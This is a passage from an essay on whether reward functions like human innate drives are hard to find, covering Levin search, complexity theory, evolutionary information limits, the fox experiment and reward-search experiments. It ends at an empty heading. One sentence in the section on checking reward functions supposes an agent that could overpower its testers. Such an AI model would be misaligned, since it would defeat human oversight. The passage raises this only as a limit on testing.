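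If you don't know which of two methods will solve your problem faster, you can run both side by side and stop when either succeeds. Marcus Hutter notes in his short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007) that this takes at most twice as long as the faster method would have taken alone. Levin's search does the same with every possible program. It works in rounds, each with twice as much time as the last. In each round it runs all programs up to a certain length and gives each a share of the time proportional to 2⁻ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits. It checks their outputs and stops at the first correct answer.

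If some program of l bits finds and checks an answer in t steps, the whole search takes at most about 2ˡ⁺¹ × t steps, so each extra bit of program length doubles this limit. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies the factor 2ˡ⁺¹ as the reason people can rarely use the method in practice.

The matching measure of difficulty is Kt. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, defines it as

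Kt(w | x) = min { |p| + log T }

Here w is the answer, x is what the searcher already has, p is a program that produces w from x, and T is the time p takes, including the time to check w. For example, a 40-bit program that needs a thousand steps gives a Kt of about 50, and the search takes around 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, steps. Levin stresses that his method goes through answers in order of Kt rather than length, because "shorter proofs may be much harder to find".

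If a four-kilobyte specification is already fully compressed, a program that prints it letter by letter must be at least 32,768 bits long. Levin's guarantee is then worthless, unless a shorter program can produce a usable specification from what the designer knows. Such a program could well exist, and might be much shorter than the specification, because the designer's x includes the whole of neuroscience.

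Levin is more hopeful than most of his colleagues about the constant factor. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping around in trees and still proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must contain some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing, though he admits this is "just a feeling". If he's right, people might guess a good reward function much sooner than we would expect from the number of candidates. But mathematicians could check their guesses at Fermat's theorem, and Kt includes the time spent checking.

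### Hard to find is different from slow to run

Bennett's logical depth is roughly the time a nearly shortest program for an object takes to run. Because it also combines short programs with long times, it is easy to confuse with the time needed to find a short program. Bennett formally defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits (*What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, 2012). Any quick explanation of a deep object therefore includes at least s bits of unexplained assumptions.

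A short program can produce the second million digits of π by computing π, throwing away the first million digits and printing the next million. It runs for a while, so the digits may be deep, though nobody has proved it. The program is easy to find for someone who knows where the digits came from. A string of zeros is shallow, because a tiny loop prints it quickly. A string of coin tosses is shallow too, because no program for it is much shorter than one that contains the tosses and prints them, and that program is fast.

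The shortest possible specification of human drives is also shallow by Bennett's definition, even if evolution spent hundreds of millions of years finding it. Nothing shorter generates it, so a program that simply prints it is about as short as any that could produce it, and it runs quickly. If anything is deep in Bennett's sense, it would be the adult brain that development and learning build from the specification.

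Bennett uses a separate term, "cryptic", for an object whose short program is computationally hard to recover from the object itself. The standard example is an encrypted message. Crypticity is closer to the problem a designer faces in trying to infer innate rules from what adults want. It is unknown whether human desires are cryptic in the technical sense.

He also proves a "slow growth law", under which a fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. The law still allows a deep object to be copied quickly. Sterile broth won't turn into bacteria by itself in any reasonable time, but if you add a single bacterium, the flask soon fills with them. So anyone who has a specimen to copy doesn't have to repeat the long history that produced it.

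### A short answer with a quick check

A recent result in mathematics shows how short an answer can be and still be hard to find. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches or shrinks volume near a given point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that the map must then be reversible as a whole.

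In July 2026 mathematicians working with Anthropic's model Claude Fable found that this is false in three dimensions. The counterexample, with the variables renamed, sends (x, y, z) to

( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy),
 y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy),
 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture is about a hundred characters long. A patient student could check by hand that its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere and that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), which means the map has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it with the proof assistant Isabelle, and others had checks in the proof assistant Lean on the day it was announced.

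Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map. He calculates that the determinant of a map of this degree could have had some 1,300 non-constant coefficients, all of which have to vanish. The map consists of three polynomials, and a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

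Tao then explains the map and makes it look much less miraculous. He splits the requirement into three properties he can work towards separately. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic splits into such a pair in three ways, so the multiplication map is already irreversible. A normalisation then makes it reversible near every point. After that, he needs a three-dimensional slice of the right shape, and one coincidence remains for which he has no fully satisfying geometric reason. As with the eight-part lock, most of the difficulty goes away once someone knows how to divide the problem, but Tao already had the answer when he divided this one.

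### Checking a reward function

A reward function has no comparable check, because reading the code doesn't tell you what an agent trained on it will want. You have to train the agent and watch what it does. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), which adapts Levin's search to agents acting in an environment, notes that the original method assumes a fast way to verify a policy (a rule for how to act). Similarly, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* notes that Levin's search doesn't work directly when we can't decide whether a program solves our problem.

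Search time grows in proportion to the time each test takes. If one candidate in a million is acceptable and each test takes a day on one computer, blind search takes about 2,700 computer-years, which a company with a few thousand computers could complete in a year. If each test means raising an agent for eighteen years, the same search takes eighteen million years of upbringing. Faster simulation would shorten the search, provided the simulated childhood still taught the agent the right things.

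An unreliable test is worse than a slow one. Suppose again that one candidate in a million is acceptable, and that the test passes every acceptable candidate but also one bad candidate in ten thousand. Out of every million candidates, one good one and about a hundred bad ones will pass. Searching longer doesn't improve these odds, because it turns up more good candidates and more bad ones in the same proportion. The designer needs 20 bits of selection, and the test supplies only about 13. A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but not if both tests leave out the same situations.

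Leaving out situations is hard to avoid. To be 95% confident that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one in ten thousand situations, you would have to watch it behave well in about 30,000, chosen at random from those it will meet. Some of those situations are in the future, and some can't be staged safely, such as one where the agent could get away with overpowering its testers. The Jacobian counterexample doesn't have this problem, because a proof covers every point.

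Evolution tested drives by reproduction under ancestral conditions, which was also what it selected for. Luck could distort the result in any one generation, but a drive could not keep passing the test for many generations while failing at reproduction. A designer's test, by contrast, is only a stand-in for what the designer wants.

### What complexity theory guarantees

Complexity theory has proved surprisingly little about which search problems have no efficient solution method. Many are widely believed to have none, and finding a good reward function looks at least as difficult as these.

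The central open problem is P versus NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. Fortnow is confident that P and NP are different but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime. He adds that the answer might have little practical effect, since P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing software handles the problems we care about perfectly well.

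A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has already turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables and some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An internal Claude model found another refutation, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Ten years earlier, Fortnow had written in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely sure of such assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them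 soon.

Levin gives an older example of the same point. Around 1960, mathematicians generally believed that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires on the order of n² steps. Andrey Kolmogorov posed the question as a challenge in his seminar, and Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method.

The refutation hasn't made real searches any faster. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), worked out from the paper's parameters that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Practical progress has come instead from AI that finds proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and says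 he failed to imagine that within five years it would be finding the proofs itself. But proofs can be checked very reliably, so this success is weak evidence of how well AI would find reward functions.

A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't show that human drives are hard to find. Such results describe how computing time grows across an infinite family of problems, and human drives are a single case. For any single answer, some fast program prints it, and the difficulty is knowing which one. A proof that P equals NP wouldn't make the drives easy to find either, even if it came with a fast algorithm, because the algorithm would only help with problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

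Valiant's result about parity functions needs no unproven assumption, but it applies to searchers that receive only total scores. Designers can also record neurons, compare species and ask people what they feel, but they lack the test evolution had, which measured exactly what it selected for. How hard the drives are to find therefore depends on who is searching and what they can test, and neither can be inferred from the length of the specification.

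## How much searching evolution did

Life on Earth is roughly four billion years old, but for most of that time nothing alive had a nervous system, so nothing could find food or warmth rewarding. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, points out that trilobites had eyes with thousands of receptors 540 million years ago, which would have been useless without a brain to process what they saw. He estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since then. So evolution has spent somewhat more than half a billion years searching for drives.

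### The computation in evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation evolutionary history involved. She wanted a rough upper bound on the computation that developing human-level AI might take, since developers could in principle imitate evolution if no more efficient method worked. In rough terms, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals are alive at any time, most of them no more complicated than a nematode worm. If each one's nervous system does some 10⁴ operations a second, together they do 10²⁵. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is in the region of 10⁴¹ operations. A supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about three million billion years to match it.

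This total covers everything that nervous systems did, in every species. Hardly any of those worms were our ancestors, and most of the operations went on moving, sensing and learning. Selection was also working on livers, limbs, immune systems and learning rules in the same animals at the same time, and nobody has a principled way to work out what share of the total to charge to drives. (The total leaves out the microbes that evolved the cell and the genetic code, and the cost of simulating the world the animals lived in.)

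The number of operations nervous systems performed is also a poor measure of how much information selection gained. A nematode's nervous system might do ten billion operations in a lifetime, but selection depends only on how many offspring the worm left.

### How much selection can learn in a generation

An older essay by Yudkowsky, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives the basic intuition. If a couple has sixteen children and the population is stable, on average two of them reproduce. Cutting sixteen possibilities down to two is three bits of selection. Yudkowsky puts the usual figure for mammals at about one bit per generation, shared across the whole gene pool.

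J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, had reached a stricter limit in 1957 by counting deaths. For a new version of a gene to replace an old one, everybody with the old one must eventually die or fail to breed because of it. In the simplest case each organism has one copy of the gene, a share p of the population has the new version, and the old version reduces its carriers' survival by a fraction s. Each generation, s(1 − p) of the population dies from having the old version, while p grows by about s·p(1 − p). That makes 1/p deaths for each unit of growth in p, so the total number of deaths, as a multiple of the population, is

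∫ dp/p = ln(1/p₀)

where the integral runs from the starting share p₀ up to 1. The strength of selection has dropped out, because stronger selection kills more animals per generation over fewer generations. If one animal in a million has the new version at the start, the deaths come to about 14 times the population. Haldane allowed for organisms with two copies of each gene and took 30 as typical. A population that can lose a tenth of each generation this way can therefore afford one replacement every 300 generations, which Nunney describes as a limit on the long-term rate of adaptive evolution.

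In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Kimura converted Haldane's cost into bits. He measured the information gained by how unlikely the result would have been by chance. Without selection, a version of a gene would take over with probability p₀, so when selection makes it take over, the gain is log₂(1/p₀) bits. Using a cost of 0.199 per generation, or 0.29 bits, Kimura estimated that our ancestors had accumulated about 10⁸ bits since the beginning of the Cambrian.

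By Kimura's measure, a replacement that starts from one animal in a million counts as 20 bits, but it may change only one letter of DNA, which takes two bits to write down. Some of the disagreement about evolution's speed comes from this difference between how unlikely a change was and how long its description is.

A few years later, Kimura estimated that a mammal species replaces one DNA letter pair roughly every two years, much faster than Haldane's limit seemed to allow (Ishii and Matsuda, *Extension of the Haldane-Muller principle of mutation load*). He concluded that most replacements make almost no difference to survival, since otherwise selection would require more deaths or failures to reproduce than a species could withstand. So we can't measure how much selection has done by counting the letters in which two species differ.

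Worden's limit, first published in 1995, applies to the traits that animals display. If half of one species has blue eyes and half has brown, while all of another species has blue, the second has one more bit of what he calls genetic information in the phenotype. He argues that, over the long run, this information can grow by at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in a species with N offspring per couple. That is one bit for four offspring, and only part of that bit goes to the brain. Using a tenth of a bit per generation for 100 million generations, he calculates an approximate upper limit of ten million bits for the design of any animal brain. This is 1.25 megabytes, a sixth of Yudkowsky's guess of 7.5 megabytes.

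### The dispute about sex

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay argued that sexual reproduction makes selection far faster. In his model, an animal has a genome of G bits, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. Children inherit a random mixture of their parents' bits, so their fitness varies by about √G. If the fitter half of the children become the next parents, average fitness rises by about √G. With a genome of 10⁸ bits, that would be around 10,000 bits per generation, compared with about one bit without sex.

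Worden thinks the model is irrelevant to any living species because it adds up the effects of separate genes. A protein doesn't fold a little better with each correct letter, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any of its enzymes is missing. Fitness is therefore more like a product, in which a single zero makes the total zero. His example is a new sense organ that requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. No animal would get all 40 bits right by chance, so he splits the organ into ten stages of four bits, each worth 2%. One animal in sixteen has the right four bits at first, and with a 2% advantage that share takes about 130 generations to reach a half. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, or about 0.03 bits per generation.

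Worden's calculation assumes that each stage must wait for the one before. MacKay points out that if the ten improvements work independently, sex allows them to spread at the same time and combine in the same descendants. Worden says his argument isn't rigorous and that others might find flaws in it, and this assumption looks like one.

There are other reasons to doubt a universal limit of one bit. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* concludes that Worden's result is either wrong or needs additional assumptions. It also reports that a computer simulation contradicted Yudkowsky's attempt to show that the human genome holds at most 25 megabytes of information.

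Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit, which explains much of the disagreement. They compare the probability ψ(u) that a population ends up in state u under selection with the probability φ(u) that it would have done so without selection. The information is

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂( ψ(u)/φ(u) )

and in one generation it can grow by at most kNC bits. N is the population size, and k is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 if there is only one parent. C measures how much fitness varies:

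C = Σ x w log₂ w

where x is the share of the population with a given genotype and w is that genotype's fitness relative to the average.

The factor N makes this limit much higher than the earlier ones. A mutation that starts as a single copy among N takes over by luck alone with probability 1/N. If selection is so harsh that only the carrier's offspring survive, the mutation takes over in one generation. This adds log₂N bits of information at a cost of log₂N, or one bit per unit of cost, and most of that cost comes from making the takeover fast. With very weak selection, the mutation spreads mostly by random drift and selection only shifts the odds, so a unit of cost can add up to N bits. Kimura and Worden got stricter limits because their models left out chance.

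For example, with a breeding population of 10,000, two parents and a modest C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that could specify a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and some reversed earlier changes.

It probably matters whether evolution was adjusting an old drive or building a new one. How fearful or sociable an animal is depends on many genes with small effects, and fast accumulation is possible in that case. A new circuit, such as a detector that is useless until something connects it to a reaction, is closer to Worden's case. MacKay's result only requires that the effects of small changes to a working animal roughly add up, so Worden's examples from protein folding don't refute it. But they do make it unsafe to apply MacKay's rate to every drive.

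### How long four kilobytes would take

The four-kilobyte specification from the previous section has 32,768 bits. If selection had to find every bit and did nothing else, each limit would imply a minimum time for the search.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Generations | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane, with 2 bits per replacement | 0.0067 | 4.9 million | 123 million |
| Kimura | 0.29 | 113,000 | 2.8 million |
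| Worden, with four offspring per couple | 1 | 32,768 | 0.8 million |
| MacKay, with a genome of 32,768 bits | about 181 | about 181 | about 4,500 |
| Example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 55 | about 1,400 |

The last two rows show how permissive those limits are, since nobody thinks human drives evolved in a few thousand years. All five rows also rely on the assumption that every bit of selection went to drives. If only a tenth did, the times would be ten times as long, and Haldane's would be 1.2 billion years, longer than animals have existed.

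However, 25 years is the length of a human generation, and most of our ancestors were small animals that bred much sooner. With Worden's figure of 100 million generations, Haldane's limit allows about 333,000 replacements, or 667,000 bits. A tenth of that is about eight kilobytes. So evolution had time to specify four kilobytes of drives even under the strictest limit, but probably not the thousands of lines that Byrnes and Cannell guessed. Under Worden's limit, it had time for the longer specification too.

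These are minimum times for a search that makes steady progress. If evolution had needed to get the whole specification right at once, rather than improving it part by part, even the age of the universe would have been far too short.

Selection may also have found far fewer bits than the specification contains. It removes changes in at least 7% of the human genome, or about 50 megabytes. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, explain why this doesn't show that selection created that much information. In one standard model of evolution, the effect of each letter can depend on all the others. A population starts with a random genome and accepts improvements until any single change would make the genome worse. With five million letters, it stops improving after about 17 successful mutations, since the expected number is ln(3L − 1) for L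 letters. Selection then protects all five million letters, even though almost all of them are unchanged from the random starting genome.

Real genomes lie somewhere between this extreme and the opposite one, where every letter matters independently. The same could be true of drives. A specification might look finely tuned, because any small change does harm, and still come from a short search that settled on the nearest thing that worked. A designer would then not need to find the same specification, and might do just as well by starting with a different one and improving it until it worked.

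Once selection has found a specification, it also has to remove harmful mutations in it, which takes little selection if the specification is short. By the formula from Hledík and colleagues for strong selection, the amount needed to maintain D bits is about Dμ/ln 2 per generation, where μ is the mutation rate. At a typical human rate of one error per hundred million letters, 32,768 bits require about 0.0005, a small part of the 0.03 in their example. So maintaining old drives would have left plenty of selection for finding new ones.

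### Starting from an ape

Humans also inherited part of their reward specification from earlier animals. Hunger, thirst, pain, fear and sexual attraction are much older than people. Marblestone told Patel that primitive reinforcement learning goes back at least to vertebrates. He also said that the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees, including those in social instincts, involve a tiny number of genes.

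Worden draws a similar conclusion from his speed limit. The rapid growth of the human brain took about two million years, less than 1% of the time that animal brains have been evolving, so he thinks we share about 99% of our brain's design with other primates. At 25 years per generation, two million years is 80,000 generations, and a tenth of a bit per generation gives 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, for everything new in the human brain, including whatever it needed for language. If Worden is right, any differences between our drives and those of earlier members of our genus must fit within that kilobyte, which is less than a page of text.

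The recent part of the search can be priced too. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees perhaps six and a half million years ago, or about 260,000 generations. With a breeding population of 10,000, a figure that geneticists often use, that makes 2.6 billion lives. Each child is born with around 60 new mutations, so every possible single-letter change to the genome turned up about 17 times on average. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is a common guess, those lives took about 2 × 10³³ operations, some fifty million times fewer than Cotra's total. (The real number of lives was probably larger, because breeding population is a measure of genetic diversity and leaves many people out.)

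That would still take the supercomputer about sixty million years, but it is a more relevant figure than 10⁴¹ for someone who already has a working ape. AI designers don't have one in a form they can run. They would also have to find the older drives or get them elsewhere, because the new drives partly depend on the old ones, as in the sketch of empathy in Alexander and Yudkowsky.

### The farm foxes

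A fox-breeding experiment shows how quickly selection can shift an existing drive. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness near Novosibirsk, in Siberia. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms, choosing animals that were calmer than most around people. His colleagues tested each pup every month by offering it food from the hand while trying to stroke it, and scored its friendliness at around seven months. They left the foxes untrained and limited their contact with people so that the scores would reflect inheritance. Only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females went on to breed.

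By the sixth generation, some pups were whimpering for attention and licking their handlers, and the researchers had to add a new top category for them. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment after Belyaev's death, reported in 1999 that 18% of pups reached this category in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. After four decades, 30 to 35 generations and about 45,000 foxes, the share was 70 to 80%. Choosing one male in twenty takes 4.3 bits of selection and choosing one female in five takes 2.3, which averages to 3.3 bits per generation. Over 35 generations, that comes to less than fifteen bytes by Yudkowsky's way of counting.

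Critics have challenged accounts that present the experiment as turning wild animals into something like dogs. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding them since the late nineteenth century. Photographs taken on those farms decades before Belyaev began show foxes sitting calmly with people, and foxes with the white patches that his team described as a by-product of selecting for tameness. Trut and colleagues replied in 2020 that Belyaev's founding foxes had behaved very differently from the friendly Canadian ones.

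The criticism mostly concerns the coats, ears and tails, and doesn't undermine the rise in tameness. But it means that the search began closer to its target than many people assumed, because the foxes had already been bred in captivity for several decades and the founders probably carried much of the useful variation. The foxes probably didn't need a new drive either. Young foxes already play and seek company, and selection may have done little more than reduce or delay their fear of people. So the experiment is good evidence that selection can adjust an existing drive with little searching, but it provides little evidence about how much searching a new drive would take.

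The breeders also selected more as a designer would than as natural selection does. They chose directly for the behaviour they wanted and could score it within months, without waiting to see how many descendants an animal left. But a friendly response to a hand holding food is unusually easy to score.

### What survivors can see

All of these figures come from a lineage in which the search succeeded. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this selection effect in 2012 for the evolution of intelligence, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises their argument. Observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, whether it evolves on one Earth-like planet in 10 or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The fact that it evolved here is therefore very weak evidence about how likely it was to evolve.

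The time it took is less informative than it seems, for the same reason. Suppose a step has a small, constant chance λ of happening each year, and observers can only exist if it happens within T years. Given that it did, the probability that it happened within the first t years is

(1 − e^(−λt)) / (1 − e^(−λT)) ≈ t/T

when λT is small. The chance λ has cancelled out. A step that takes ten billion years on average and one that takes ten trillion would look almost the same to anyone who exists because it happened within the first billion.

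This applies to drives if observers need them. A species that writes about its own evolution has to cooperate well enough to have writing and teachers, so it will find social drives in its past even if almost every similar lineage failed to evolve them. If almost every one did fail, a designer who repeated the search under the same conditions should expect it to take much longer than ours did, and usually to fail.

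Other species provide better evidence, because we could observe them whatever they had evolved. Shulman and Bostrom considered the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants, and concluded that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". Shulman describes the remaining uncertainty in slides on the website of MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. All these animals share a flatworm-like ancestor with us, so evolving a crow's intelligence from that ancestor seems relatively easy. But the last step to human intelligence could still be hard, or evolution could have been lucky to find an ancestor whose brain was unusually easy to extend.

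The same method gives mixed results for drives. Birds, mammals, and some frogs, fish and beetles look after their young. Many of these lineages evolved parental care independently, so evolution seems to find some form of it quite readily. Concern for strangers, or for fairness when nobody is watching, has no comparable record of independent origins, and luck may have played a larger part in how it evolved.

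The premise that evolution did a lot of searching therefore holds, though it did less than billions of years suggests. Even the last stretch, from an ape's drives to ours, took billions of lives, and the stretch before it took far more. But these numbers don't show that a better search method would need as many, and at one bit per generation, a few kilobytes of drives could have evolved in under a million years. The size of evolution's search is weak evidence that designers would find the search difficult, since they can test candidates in artificial agents and count how many it takes to find one that works.

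## Experiments that search for reward functions

Researchers have searched for reward functions in artificial worlds since at least 1991, when David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved simulated creatures. Each creature inherited one network that evaluated its situation and another that chose its actions and learned from those evaluations. Evolution could therefore change what the creatures learned to pursue as well as how they behaved at birth. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, count this among the work closest to their own but say it lacked a theoretical framework. They supplied one by treating the best reward function as the solution to a search problem.

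### The optimal reward problem

The definition needs a learner A, a set R of reward functions it could use, a distribution P of environments it might live in, and a fitness function F that scores a whole lifetime. In the notation of a longer follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), the best reward function is

r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E_{e ∼ P} E_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩} [ F(h) ]

A reward function r is judged by its average score over many lifetimes. In each lifetime, the learner uses r in a randomly drawn environment e, and F scores the resulting record h. The best reward function has the highest average score. The learner receives r but not F.

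One candidate in R rewards fitness itself, for example with one point for each child. The best reward function in R must do at least as well as this candidate, because the candidate is in R too. But it can do far better, as one of the 2010 experiments shows. A simulated bird lives in a tiny maze with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see a worm only when standing on it. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

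With a reward only for eating, which was what the designers wanted, the bird ate 1.1 worms in an average lifetime. It did better with no reward at all, moving at random and eating 60.5. The best reward function the search found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird hadn't done recently in the same place. With that function, the bird ate 408.7.

A reward for novelty helps the bird because its planning model ignores where it has already looked. Without the reward, it keeps expecting worms where it found them before and gets stuck. A bird with a better memory wouldn't need the reward. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by trying to maximise its descendants, and that rewards for eating or sex are useful only because no animal has that understanding.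 In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis similarly argue that well-chosen rewards can partly make up for an artificial agent's limits.

The best reward also depends on the environments. If food were always in the same corner, a reward for standing in that corner would be useful. If food moves from one lifetime to the next, the reward function has to refer to something more general, such as being fed, and leave the location to learning. In another of their experiments, the agent had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions included a reward for opening boxes, so the agent played with the empty boxes and had already learned to open them when the food arrived.

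This means a goal alone doesn't determine a reward function. Human drives evolved to suit a human learner in ancestral conditions, so an AI designer whose system learns differently may need different drives to get the same behaviour.

### Hungry–Thirsty

The best-known test case from the 2009 paper is a game called Hungry–Thirsty. The agent lives on a six-by-six grid that walls divide into four connected rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one lifetime to the next. Each time the agent eats, it stops being hungry for one step and its fitness goes up by one. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After drinking, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

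The reward function has only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 versions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The first two numbers differ by 0.04, which acts as a penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone had such a penalty, but only penalties within a fairly narrow range worked, and performance peaked at 0.04. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but they made drinking so attractive that the agent didn't eat enough.

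The small negative rewards are there because the learner starts out expecting almost nothing from any action. If ordinary experience brings slightly negative rewards, the actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores. Reward functions that gave a positive number for being fed and zero for everything else did very poorly, and the researchers think this is because they couldn't produce that effect. Someone who looked only at the game would have no reason to include the penalty for being hungry and not thirsty.

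With only 3,240 candidates, a search can try them all. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the four numbers with small computer programs and evolved them by mutation and selection. These beat the best reward from the exhaustive search because they weren't limited to a coarse list of values. Niekum then added the agent's position on the grid to the existing inputs, hunger and thirst. This made far more programs possible, but the search lagged behind the one with fewer inputs only until about the tenth generation, then did slightly better. Adding two or four irrelevant inputs, all random numbers, slowed the search relatively little. This fits the earlier conclusion that the shape of a search space matters more than its size. A program with a useless input can still be mostly right, and selection can remove the useless part later.

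### A search over twelve numbers

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) is the most direct recent test of how hard innate drives are to find. Metoyer published the protocol, including the statistical tests and their predicted outcomes, before running the search, so the results are unlikely to come from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

The agents live in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each agent has four needs, which start at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An event relieves each one: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing a door or box. Every need has a weight w, a relief (how much one event reduces it) and a refill rate, which makes twelve numbers in all. If h is the list of needs, the total drive is

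V(h) = Σ wₖhₖ²

and the reward at each step is the fall in V. In one of the reward functions that the search produced, picking something up has a weight of 0.632 and a relief of 0.633. The first pickup takes that need from 0.5 to 0, which earns 0.632 × 0.25, or about 0.16. The need never refills, so later pickups earn nothing. Agents receive this reward on top of the ordinary reward for completing the task.

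Metoyer tested 120 candidates chosen at random and 120 chosen by CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary method that concentrates each new batch of guesses around the best earlier ones. Each candidate had six training runs of about two million steps, three on each of two tasks. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key and get through a locked door. In UnlockPickup, it must unlock a door and pick up a box behind it. The three best candidates from each method then had 20 more runs each, bringing the total to 1,560 runs. The computing cost about $22.

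The score is the agent's average success rate throughout training, so it rewards fast learning as well as eventual success. CMA-ES seemed better at first, with a best score of 0.707 against 0.610 for random search. In additional runs, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower and all three random search finalists scored higher, which put random search ahead. The top score among 120 candidates is partly due to luck, especially when each candidate has had only three runs per task. Metoyer thinks this explains the drop in the CMA-ES scores but not the rise in the random search scores, which may come from differences between the two sets of runs.

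The final comparison used a third task, KeyCorridor, that had played no part in the search. In it, the agent must open a side room to get a key and then unlock a different door. Each reward had 20 new runs on each task. The table gives the score and, in brackets, the number of runs in which the agent solved the task.

| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
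| Best from random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Task reward only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Task reward plus novelty bonus | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Metoyer's earlier hand-designed reward | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

Both searches found drives that helped on every task, including the one task the searches had not used. The hand-designed reward did much better on KeyCorridor, but Metoyer had picked the events that matter there, counting only key pickups and the opening of the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where it had to use general events, it did worse than either searched reward.

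Metoyer suggests that the searched drives fail on KeyCorridor because the agent uses up its reward for opening doors on an ordinary door, which it has to open before it can reach the locked one. This explanation is untested, and the hand-designed reward also differed in having needs that refill. Still, nothing in the training tasks depended on telling one door from another, so the search could not have learned that the distinction would matter.

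### One in sixteen

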